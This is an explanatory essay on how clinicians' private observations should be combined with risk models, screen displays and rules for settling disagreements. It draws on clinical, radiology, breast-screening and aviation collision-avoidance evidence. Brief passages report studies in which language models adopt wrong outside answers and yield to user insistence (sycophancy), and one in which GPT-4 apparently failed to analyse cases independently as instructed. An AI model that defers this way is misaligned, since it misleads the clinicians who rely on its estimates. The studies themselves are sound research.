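Some observations are too rare to be useful as a field in the model. If a sign appears in one patient in 5,000, the 50,000 records used to build a model would include about ten cases of it. Meehl's sociologist had no broken legs among his 750 cases, so a field for them would have had no weight.

Experts can sometimes supply the missing weights. Dana and Thomas found that formulas based only on clinicians' speculations could perform well against formulas fitted to data. Giving every predictor the same weight can also work. Dawes used three facts about applicants to predict how the psychology faculty at Oregon would later rate them as graduate students. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.38 for fitted weights and 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings, although the last figure covers only 23 students. Dawes advises having at least 15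 to 20 cases per predictor before relying on fitted weights.

Equal weights work well for facts that each matter a little. If a broken leg counted the same as the professor's age or introversion, it would barely change the prediction that he would go to the movies. A rare, decisive fact needs either an explicit exception or a person who can overrule the formula.

Recording observations also takes time. Suppose nurses on a 30-patient ward fill in five extra fields for each patient three times a day, and each field takes 20 seconds. That adds two and a half hours of work a day. CONCERN avoids this by using charting that nurses already do, and Arvelo and colleagues use the pager messages that clinicians already send one another.

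People may also distort a report to get the answer they want. Suppose nurses tick a "worried" box for 50% of the patients who deteriorate and 5% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. They then notice that a tick brings a doctor sooner, and start ticking the box for 60% of the patients who deteriorate and 20% of the others. The ratio falls to 3. The model will overestimate the risk for patients with a tick until somebody refits it. After that, an honest nurse's tick will also count for less, which gives her a reason to exaggerate.

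A nurse who wants to avoid a compulsory call could leave a mild sign unrecorded. Charting frequency can also be manipulated, since anyone who knows how CONCERN works can raise a score by taking extra readings. Gleason suggests that this might even be useful, as a more effective way for nurses to show their worry, but that would hold only while nurses reserved the extra readings for patients they were worried about.

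### Telling a conversational AI

A nurse can describe an observation to a conversational AI in plain words, even if no form has a box for it. The AI's language model has learned from a vast amount of text, so it can connect a dialysis catheter with the danger of extra fluid even if the hospital has never coded the two together. This removes much of the problem with rare facts.

But when the nurse types that the woman's knees are mottled, the AI has only his report. How far that should move the estimate depends, as before, on how reliable an observer he is. A colleague may know that he is careful, or that the lamp over that bed makes everyone look grey. The AI usually lacks this information and can't go and look.

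Even if the report were perfectly reliable, the model would have to revise the probability correctly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested language models from five families before they had any training as assistants, and found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' rule more closely.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested language models on tasks that included identifying invented proteins from a series of measurements. Because the setting was invented, the researchers could calculate the exact probabilities a model should assign after each result, and the model couldn't have memorized the answer. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the right probabilities exactly in the simpler version and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they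 could also run code, they came close to the right answer even in problems with no exact formula.

Arithmetic is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a good model. The probabilities were known for the proteins, but they aren't for the nurse's report. If an AI ignores the overlap between the mottling and the woman's record, it will get 17% instead of 4% even if its arithmetic is correct.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the likelihood ratio and a formula to update the odds. The method hides the current probability from the language model so that it can't influence how strong the new evidence seems.

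The paper's formula includes a factor that can reduce the effect of each new observation to allow for overlap with earlier ones. A factor of 0.5 reduces a ratio of 10 to its square root, about 3.2, so a 2% risk rises to 6%. But using the same factor for every observation would also weaken a report that was entirely new information. An AI with access to the chart could instead estimate how much of the mottling her pulse and blood pressure already explain.

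### Evidence or insistence?

An AI that takes people's word for things may also give way when it shouldn't. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this in twelve models with more than ten million trials. They measured how likely a model thought each answer was, then supplied an answer from outside, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137. (It is 127.) They describe the result roughly like this:

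log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + effect of the outside evidence

A model that follows Bayes' rule has w = 1. In the arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their initial odds. Suppose a model initially gives answer A nine times the probability of answer B, then gets evidence that favours B by 3 to 1. The final odds should still favour A by 3 to 1. With w = 0.4, the initial odds count as only about 2.4 to 1, so the final odds favour B.

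The models changed their initial view less when a user stated a value than when a tool returned the same value. That might be sensible on a ward, where a monitor reading is usually more precise than a remark. But the calculator example shows that a tool can also be wrong, and the nurse may be the only one who has noticed that a sensor has slipped off.

Being able to spot a wrong answer did not reliably stop models from adopting it. In logic problems, models that correctly rejected an answer when asked only to check it adopted that answer in 93% to 100% of cases when it was presented as outside evidence. In scientific problems, the rate was as high as 99.4% in some tests. The models included versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the strongest current systems may do better. A model could also check the answers to these problems itself, which it cannot do with the state of a patient's skin.

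Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. It is hard to measure when the user might be right, because the model should then sometimes change its answer. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how far new information should move a model's stated probability, and compares that with how far the probability actually moved.

Repeating a claim is usually weak evidence. Suppose the AI questions the nurse's report and he replies that he is certain. If nurses who really saw mottling reply that way 90% of the time, and nurses who were mistaken do so 75% of the time, his reply has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which would raise a 17% risk to about 20%. An AI that raises its estimate to 60% because he sounds annoyed is yielding to insistence. But if he adds that the blotches have spread above the knee since lunch, that is new evidence, and the estimate should change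 again.

### What the AI should ask

Suppose the nurse types that 2% can't be right because the woman looks awful. A good response would start with a question about what he saw, since "awful" could mean mottled skin, grey lips or confusion, and these have different likelihood ratios. The next questions would be about how clearly he saw it. If he saw mottled skin, for example, were the blotches on both knees, were they there this morning, and was the light good?

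The next question should help distinguish the possible explanations. The woman may have poor circulation, or she may just be cold. Suppose the blotches remain after ten minutes under a blanket in 80% of patients with poor circulation and 20% of those who are cold. If hers remain, the odds of poor circulation relative to cold are four times what they were before. The blood pressure in the record may also be hours old, and a new reading would show whether it has changed.

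The AI should ask the nurse a question only if the answer could change what he does. Here a new blood pressure reading could decide whether he calls a doctor, so it is worth taking two minutes to get one. If the patient is also hard to wake, the AI should tell him to call the doctor now and ask its questions later.

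## What should the screen show, and when?

If the screen shows only "2%", the nurse can't tell whether the estimate already includes part of what worries him, or whether it is based on a blood pressure from four hours ago. The table lists some lines a hospital could add to the screen.

| Line on the screen | What the nurse can do with it |
|---|---|
| Uses pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, but not skin colour | Treat the mottling as new evidence, apart from its overlap with pulse and blood pressure |
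| Blood pressure taken four hours ago | Take it again |
| 20 of 1,000 patients with similar records deteriorated | Judge how much data lies behind the 2% |
| Estimates run low for patients on beta-blockers | Trust the estimate less if she takes one |

The number of patients matters because one deterioration among 50 patients would also give 2%, but far less reliably.

All these lines look useful, but extra information on a screen can change how people decide without making them more accurate.

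### Telling people what the model lacks

Holstein and colleagues tested a list of missing inputs with 664 people who estimated the sale prices of 24 houses. Each person saw eight facts about a house and a model's estimate of its price. The model used five of the facts but lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12, which supplied the main results.

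Some participants received no message about the facts the model lacked. Others learned once, at the start, which three facts were missing. The rest also saw those three facts highlighted beside every house.

People's estimates were closer to the true price than the model's in every group, by an average of about $17,500 with no message, $15,600 with the single message and $20,200 with constant reminders. Neither kind of message improved accuracy by more than chance could explain. People with little experience browsing for homes did slightly worse with the single message than with none, perhaps because it made them distrust the model without helping them correct it. One experienced participant gave the missing facts as a reason to ignore the model altogether.

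Constant reminders did change how experienced people worked. Their estimates became much easier to predict from the model's figure and the three missing facts. One person used this private evidence sensibly, taking the model's figure to describe a house with average materials and one or two bathrooms, then adjusting the price up or down.

The task may have been too easy for the reminders to help. With only eight facts to look at and feedback on 12 houses, people in all the groups learned to use the number of bathrooms and the materials rating. A nurse has a much longer record to read and gets far less feedback.

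Highlighting everything the model lacks could also encourage people to count the same information twice. Heating type predicted house prices well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the facts already in the model contained most of the same information. Participants gave heating little weight, perhaps because ten of the 12 houses with feedback had the same type. Mottled skin may overlap with a model's inputs in the same way, but a ward that has never recorded mottling can't check whether it does.

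### Averaging by habit

People who have private evidence don't always limit its use to the cases where it matters. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using nearly the same weights for every product, whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't have. This raised their errors by 20% to 61%.

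In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies, but his doctor has seen his broken leg and puts the chance at 1%. A doctor who always splits the difference would estimate about 45%, which is far too high for a man with his leg in plaster.

On an earlier Friday, the professor's leg was fine but he seemed a little tired. The doctor guessed 60%, and averaging that with the formula's 90% gave 75%. If tired professors go 88% of the time, the formula alone was much closer. To get both Fridays right, the doctor would have to give his own view a weight of about 7% on the earlier Friday and 100% on the later one.

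Balakrishnan and colleagues found that showing people which inputs the algorithm used cut the errors by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it worked. In a separate experiment, encouraging people to adjust the algorithm's estimate only for information that they alone had, instead of averaging that estimate with their own, cut errors by 34%. On a ward, the instruction might read: "Start from 2%. Change it only for something you have noticed that isn't on this list."

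Researchers often measure averaging by the *weight of advice*, which *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses to compare people's answers before and after they see a model's prediction:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

A weight of 1 means that the person adopted the model's answer, and 0.5 means that they moved halfway from their own answer to the model's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, the average weight was 0.51. The experts could have produced that average by moving about halfway each time, or by adopting the AI's answer in about half the cases and ignoring it in the rest.

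People may also give a model too little weight because they overrate their own judgment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people neglected an AI's predictions more for this reason than because they doubted the AI. If that holds on a ward, a line about the model's record may do little to correct this unless the screen also shows how often the nurse has been right in similar cases.

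### Judging before or after seeing the estimate

Showing people the model's answer at once may sway them towards it, but having them commit to their own answer first may make them unwilling to change it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 X-ray images for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, while the other eight made a diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the output.

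| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's flagged findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on findings with little expected disagreement | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on the same kind of findings | 62% | 66% |

Overall accuracy means little here, because only about 7% of the possible findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored about 93%. The last two rows are more informative. Showing the AI's output at once raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong, so it would improve accuracy overall if the AI were right more than two-thirds of the time. The AI was right about 94% of all findings. But with so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance.

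Whether radiologists saw the AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis mattered mostly for findings that didn't need immediate care. When they saw the output at once, they reported 76% of the findings of this type that the AI had flagged, compared with 65% when they diagnosed first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully when more was at stake.

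Those who diagnosed first rarely reconsidered. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found similar stubbornness in urgent medical decisions. People read short cases against a countdown, and a recommendation appeared partway through. In 58 instances, someone had already chosen an answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and the person switched to a wrong answer in only two of them. But when the recommendation was right, people kept an earlier wrong answer in 51 instances and switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15.

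Doctors were more willing to change their answers in a randomized trial that gave them written comments from an AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Some doctors could use the AI from the start, while the others answered first and then received its opinion and a summary of where their answer and the AI's agreed and disagreed.

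Doctors who answered first improved from 75% to 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who had it from the start scored 85%, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for their lead of about nine points on the questions about the final diagnosis and next steps. They were also faster, taking 631 seconds per case compared with 688 for the other group. That gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. The AI was GPT-4, which is an old model by now, and a more accurate one would probably strengthen the case for showing its answer early.

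The trial also revealed a problem with asking the person first. Doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. A nurse who types in his opinion before asking for the AI's may get his own opinion back and take it for confirmation. To prevent this, the system could produce its estimate before it receives his opinion.

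Neither the veterinary study nor the trial tested what happens when a person has evidence the AI lacks. In the veterinary study, the radiologists and the AI had the same X-ray, and in the trial, the doctors gave the AI the whole written case. The argument for having the nurse look at the woman's knees before he sees the estimate is that a low estimate then can't affect how carefully he looks.

### Explanations

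There is weaker evidence for explaining how the model arrived at 2% than for listing its inputs. In the first two experiments of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people followed a clear model with few inputs no more closely than an opaque one with many. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to rely on an AI despite large errors they might otherwise have noticed.

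*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) found that people adjusted a forecast less when they could see how the algorithm had built it up from its components. But letting them change the components cancelled the benefits. These people were less inclined to adjust a forecast, but when they did, they made the largest changes and the largest errors. This is a reason to let the nurse correct an outdated blood pressure but not the weight the model gives it.

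The written comments in the trial by Everett and colleagues are a more promising kind of explanation because they are about where the doctor and the AI differ. We can't tell from the trial how much the comments helped, because doctors who had the AI from the start could also choose to see the comments.

### Showing uncertainty

How a screen shows uncertainty can matter as much as the number. The veterinary radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle at 60% or above. Among those who saw the output at once, 20% reported a finding when the AI's confidence was 55% to 59%, and 48% did when it was 60% to 65%. Among those who diagnosed first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Real differences between the findings probably explain some of the jump, but the triangle seems to have added to it. If a ward's screen turns estimates red at 5%, nurses will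 probably treat 4.9% and 5.1% very differently.

When there are several possible answers, a system can instead show a *prediction set*, a short list that should include the right answer a chosen share of the time. *Conformal prediction*, the method that Hullman and colleagues examine, builds such lists from past cases kept out of the model's training. For a 90% list based on 99 past cases, it works like this:

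1. For each past case, take the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1.
2. Sort the 99 results and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

Suppose a model examines a photograph of a patient's skin and estimates a 60% chance of eczema, 25% psoriasis, 10% melanoma and 5% everything else. The doctor sees a list that names eczema and psoriasis but doesn't show that eczema is more likely. The list also leaves out melanoma, although a 10% chance of a deadly cancer is a good reason to order a test.

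The 90% is also an average over patients. A method could include the right answer 95% of the time for four-fifths of patients and only 70% of the time for the rest, and still reach 90% overall. Hullman and colleagues point out that even some published papers wrongly present the figure as a guarantee for an individual patient.

A prediction set would be nearly useless to the nurse, because it could contain only "will deteriorate", "won't deteriorate" or both. A well-calibrated probability is better, because he can compare it with the threshold for calling a doctor.

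### Making people pause

Some designers add a step that forces people to think before they accept a model's answer. Holstein and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a newer study, didn't test a forced pause, but it found that the AI's estimates pulled experts' final answers more strongly when the experts were under time pressure.

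Disagreement can also slow people down without any prompt. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people chose a diagnosis and then heard an AI confirm or contradict it. On average, they settled on a final answer 2.7 seconds after a confirmation and 6.0 seconds after a contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference to these times. Even when people took longer, the AI's advice still strongly affected their final answers.

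A pause makes most sense when the nurse's judgment and the model's estimate support different actions. If he makes 60 checks in a shift and four of them produce a conflict, a 30-second prompt takes up two minutes of the shift when it appears only for conflicts and half an hour when it appears for every check. The system can detect a conflict only if he has recorded his own judgment, which also takes time.

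Frequent prompts may also lose their effect. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received advice more often were less likely to follow it, though the link was weak and doesn't prove that frequency was the cause.

### Choosing which facts to highlight

A patient's record can hold far more than a nurse has time to read, so an algorithm may have to choose a few facts to put on the screen. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies how it should choose. In the paper's model, the algorithm has the whole record but can show only a limited number of facts. The person infers the rest and then decides.

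Suppose the facts in a record are yes-or-no and unrelated to one another, and the screen is meant to give the person the most accurate picture of the whole record. If it has to show the same facts for every patient, it should show those with the largest p(1 − p), where p is the share of patients for whom the answer is yes. If it can show different facts for different patients, it should show the most surprising ones, those with the largest (x − p)², where x is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

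Suppose half of patients have high blood pressure and 2% are on dialysis. A fixed screen with room for one fact shows blood pressure, because 0.25 is larger than 0.02. For a patient on dialysis, a screen that varies by patient shows dialysis, because 0.96 is larger than 0.25. Dialysis was the fact that mattered in Adam Hart's case.

Surprise alone is a poor guide to what the screen should show when facts overlap or differ in importance. In a simulation using survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, Guo and Spiess measured how well a simulated reader could infer a home's value and other features from what the algorithm showed.

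| Facts shown | Remaining error (1 = nothing shown) |
|---|---|
| The ten most surprising for each home | 0.46 |
| The same ten for every home, chosen to limit overlap | 0.39 |
| All 43 | 0.24 |
| Ten chosen for each home, allowing for overlap and importance | 0.16 |
| As many as help, chosen the same way (typically 25) | 0.13 |

Showing fewer facts can work better because a true fact can mislead. Suppose a third of patients have only a fever, a third have only a rash and a third have neither. If the screen shows just "no rash" for a patient with neither, the reader's estimate of the chance of fever rises from one-third to one-half, even though the patient has no fever.

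However, the last two rows overstate what a hospital could achieve. The algorithm used each home's actual value to choose which facts to show, although it could not show the value itself. A hospital algorithm could not do the same, because nobody knows in advance whether a patient will deteriorate. The simulation's readers were also formulas, not people.

Guo and Spiess call a reader *naive* if he takes the highlighted facts at face value, and *sophisticated* if he also works out why the algorithm chose them. For example, an algorithm that shows only one of two yes-or-no facts could show the first when their answers match and the second when they differ. A reader who knows this rule learns both facts from the one shown, while any other reader has to guess the missing one. The best rules for sophisticated readers can be this strange, and no known method finds them efficiently in every case,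 so Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers.

Private evidence complicates the choice because the designer seldom knows what the person has noticed. Guo and Spiess prove that extra evidence can't increase a sophisticated reader's average squared error. The worst case is therefore a reader with no private evidence, and the best display for that reader also gives the best guarantee for everyone else. The proof doesn't hold for naive readers. The guarantee is also very cautious. A screen designed for someone who can't see the patient might use a line to report that she is on oxygen, which the nurse can already see.

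Letting hospital software learn by trial and error which display works best can be slow, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*. The software gets no data on what the nurse would have done with a different display. In the worst case, the number of patients it needs grows in proportion to the number of display rules it might use, so 1,000 rules need about ten times as many patients as 100. If the software had all the nurse's evidence and information on how he might respond to each display, 1,000 rules would need only about 1.5 times as many. A ward would do better to test two or three displays than to let software try hundreds.

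### A screen for the nurse and one for the radiologist

When the nurse has private evidence, the results support a screen that lists the model's inputs and tells him to depart from the estimate only because of something not listed. Balakrishnan and colleagues found large benefits from both the list and the instruction, but in predicting sales. Holstein and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy from a similar list, so the benefit probably depends on the task. Recording the nurse's view first gives the ward a record of what he thought before the estimate could influence him, but the case for doing so rests mainly on argument.

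When the person and the AI have the same evidence, showing the AI's answer at once seems to work about as well as asking for the person's answer first, and may save time. The evidence for this is one small study of veterinary radiologists and one moderate-sized trial with written cases. Showing the AI's answer at all can also help very little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that once an AI handled the cases where it was confident, showing people its predictions for the others added almost nothing.

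The nurse's instruction would be a mistake on a radiologist's screen. A radiologist often has no private evidence, so following the instruction would lead her to accept nearly everything the AI reports, including false alarms that radiologists could sometimes recognize on the same chest X-rays. It would be better to show her exactly where the AI marked a problem and how often its marks of that kind have been right.

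## Which procedures settle a disagreement well?

However good the screen is, the nurse's judgment and the model's estimate will sometimes support different actions, so the ward needs a procedure for settling the disagreement. The simplest is a fixed rule for combining two yes-or-no answers.

Suppose a person has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a model has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to miss a case the person missed than one the person caught, and the same is true of false alarms.

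If either the person or the model may raise the alarm, a case is missed only when both miss it, which happens 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time. Sensitivity rises to 97%, but specificity falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. If both must agree, sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% and specificity is 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%. If a second person, as accurate as the first, decides only the cases on which the first person and the model disagree, sensitivity is 91.2% and specificity is 98.8%.

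The table shows what this means for 1,000 people, ten of whom have the condition.

| Rule | Cases found (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 8.0 | 50 |
| Model alone | 8.5 | 99 |
| Either may raise the alarm | 9.7 | 144 |
| Both must agree | 6.8 | 5 |
| A second person breaks ties | 9.1 | 12 |

The person and the model disagree about roughly 142 of the 1,000 people. Acting on all of these disagreements instead of none finds 2.9 more cases and adds about 139 false alarms, or 48 for each extra case. So letting either one raise the alarm is better than requiring both to agree only if a miss is more than 48 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of people had the condition instead of 1%, a miss would only have to be about four times as bad.

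### Breaking ties with a second person

The tie-breaker looks much the best in the table, but only because I assumed that the second person is as accurate on disputed cases as on ordinary ones. Disputed cases are usually harder. If he could do no better than guess, the rule would find 8.3 cases and raise 74 false alarms, which is hardly an improvement on leaving the decision to the first person. (Some statisticians have proposed guessing on purpose. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe a method that counts a random share of disputed cases as positive to keep error rates within set limits. Two patients with identical results can then get different diagnoses.)

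*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the tie-breaking rule on six existing datasets, including photographs of skin lesions, deepfake videos and geopolitical forecasts. The rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the model alone was more accurate than either in every dataset.

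Under this rule, the model's answer stands unless two people reject it. If each person is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, two people wrongly overrule a correct model 0.2² = 4% of the time and rightly overrule a mistaken one 0.8² = 64% of the time. The rule is therefore more accurate than the model alone if the model is right less than about 94% of the time. Real people do worse because their errors are not independent. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with each other more than with the model, even after allowing for chance, so the second person often repeated the first one's mistake.

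Berger and colleagues still recommend the rule that a person must approve every decision. In the skin and deepfake tasks, though, the people and the model judged the same images. A second nurse who examines the woman's knees is in a better position than those people were, because the model has no information about her skin.

### When the person and the model make the same mistakes

Errors can also overlap between the person and the model. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* represents the overlap with a covariance c:

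P(both flag a true case) = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + c

In the example, c can be at most 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12, because the two can't agree on more true cases than the person flags. The paper uses half this maximum to represent moderate overlap, and does the same for false alarms.

| Overlap in errors | Either may raise the alarm | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 found, 144 false alarms | 6.8 found, 5 false alarms |
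| Moderate | 9.1 found, 121 false alarms | 7.4 found, 27 false alarms |
| Maximum | 8.5 found, 99 false alarms | 8.0 found, 50 false alarms |

As the person's and the model's flags overlap more, letting either raise the alarm finds fewer extra cases, and requiring both to agree removes fewer false alarms. At maximum overlap, the person flags nobody whom the model doesn't flag, so the first rule gives the same results as the model alone and the second gives the same results as the person alone.

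Fanshawe and colleagues explain that a hospital needs results from its nurses and its model on the same patients to work out which row applies to it. Separate studies of each are not enough.

Overlap also increases the number of cases that both miss, from 0.3 per 1,000 people to 0.9 with moderate overlap and 1.5 with maximum overlap. No procedure for settling disagreements will find these cases, because the two agree on them.

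### Two readers and an arbiter

Breast screening programmes with two human readers have used all of these rules or close variants. A Dutch programme recalled a woman for further tests if either radiologist wanted them. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, among 99,013 screens, the second radiologist added 612 recalls, which found 82 more cancers. That is 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, far fewer than the 48 in my example, because Dutch radiologists recall very few women.

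Requiring both readers to agree would cause screening to miss more cancers. In Norway, only one of the two radiologists had flagged 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*.

England uses arbitration instead. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analyses a year of routine data on 805,206 women at 33 centres.

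| | Women | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|
| First reader wanted a recall | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader wanted a recall | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The arbiters cleared 16,994 women, more than the 11,562 whom only the second reader had flagged. They must therefore also have cleared at least 5,432 women whom the first reader had flagged. With arbitration, two readers can thus recall fewer women than one reader would.

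The second reader also found more cancers. Only the second reader had flagged 627 of the 7,055, or 9%. These tended to be smaller and less aggressive, and a larger share had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, point out that finding more such cancers isn't always a benefit, since some might never have caused harm.

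The English figures don't include cancers found later in women whom the arbiters cleared, but the Norwegian study's figures do. There, the two radiologists discuss any woman whom either has flagged and call in a third if they can't agree. They cleared 30,242 women this way, and 117 of them (0.39%) developed symptoms of a cancer within two years, compared with 0.17% of women whom neither radiologist had flagged. The next round of screening found another 277 cancers in the cleared women. So the radiologists were right about nearly 99% of the women they cleared, but the cleared women still had more than twice the usual risk, so a programme could invite them back sooner than the rest.

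### What an arbiter has to add

Arbitration can only settle disagreements that reach the arbiter. Only some English centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper and colleagues compared the two arrangements in data on 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader saw no problem, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

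Second readers who can see that the first reader recalled a woman seem to agree in some cases they would otherwise have questioned, and at many centres those cases skip arbitration. Centres that hid the first reader's decision recalled slightly fewer women and found about as many cancers. However, first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, which hiding their decisions from the second reader can't explain, so the centres must have differed in other ways.

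In breast cancer screening in north-east Scotland, second readers can choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The researchers detected no effect on how many cancers each pair of readers found, but the study had only 11 readers and no data on cancers found between screenings.

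The Scottish arbiter also sees both earlier opinions, and so might side with the senior reader. An arbiter who has the same training as the readers, sees the same image and knows their opinions adds at most a third vote, which can be of little use on hard cases. In the London study, arbiters did no better than chance at distinguishing cancers that screening had missed from the AI's false alarms.

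An arbiter can do better with information the first two judgments lacked, such as an earlier mammogram, an extra X-ray view or the woman's answer to a question about a lump. Arbiters have time for this because they see few cases. In *Arbitration cancers*, Garnett (2011) counted 5,635 arbitrations over two rounds of screening at one service in the English Midlands. Arbiters sent 1,519 of the women for further tests, which found 128 cancers.

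On a ward, a senior nurse who reads the same chart and gives an opinion adds the equivalent of a third vote. She would help more by going to the bedside.

### A rule fixed in advance

Sometimes there is no time for an arbiter. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system (TCAS or ACAS) that tracks nearby aircraft. It first gives a *traffic advisory*, which warns the crew that another aircraft is close. If the danger persists, it gives a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

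On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were on a collision course at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The only controller at work in Zurich was handling a late arrival at another screen and noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision. The table follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

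| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | System advises "descend", and the crew does so | System advises "climb", as the crew begins to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | System advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear | |
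| 8 | | System advises a faster climb |

When a copilot in the Tupolev pointed out the advice to climb, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two planes collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if the collision-avoidance system had not reacted. The planes would also have avoided each other if both crews had followed the system. They collided because one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller.

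A similar conflict had nearly caused a disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. A Japan Airlines 747 was climbing out of Tokyo when a controller told its crew to descend. The system then advised them to climb, but the captain kept descending, while the crew of a Japan Airlines DC-10 followed their own system's advice and also descended. According to EUROCONTROL (2022), the 747's captain believed the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. The planes missed each other by about 10 metres according to Fullbrook (2002), though other estimates are larger. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) lists 88 passengers and 12 crew as injured, all on the 747.

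A fixed rule is of little use if only some of the people involved know it, and both crews at Überlingen had some reason to be unsure what to do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had told pilots in its 1997 training guidance to follow the system if it conflicted with a controller, and ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this after the accident. But ICAO's operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement", and the Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collisions.

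### The rule today

ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003) made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, the ground ahead or a sudden change in wind take priority over the advisory. Pilots must tell the controller as soon as they can, and controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. The main requirements remain in British law, in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

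Seeing the other aircraft does not cancel the advice, because the one in view may not be the one that triggered it, and sight can mislead, particularly at night. The Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing about 20 kilometres away, almost a minute before the collision. According to the BFU, neither crew could judge the other plane's height or path well enough to choose a manoeuvre, because it was dark and they had nothing to compare it with. They could tell little more than that it was getting closer. The Tupolev's navigator said the Boeing would pass beneath them. In Japan, the crews could also see each other, according to FlightGlobal (2001).

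The controller may also know less than the system. FlightGlobal notes that his radar picture updates more slowly. At Überlingen it refreshed every 12 seconds, so when the controller told the Tupolev's crew where the Boeing was, his screen did not yet show that the Boeing had begun to descend. (ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) proposed studying ways to send the advice to controllers' screens automatically.)

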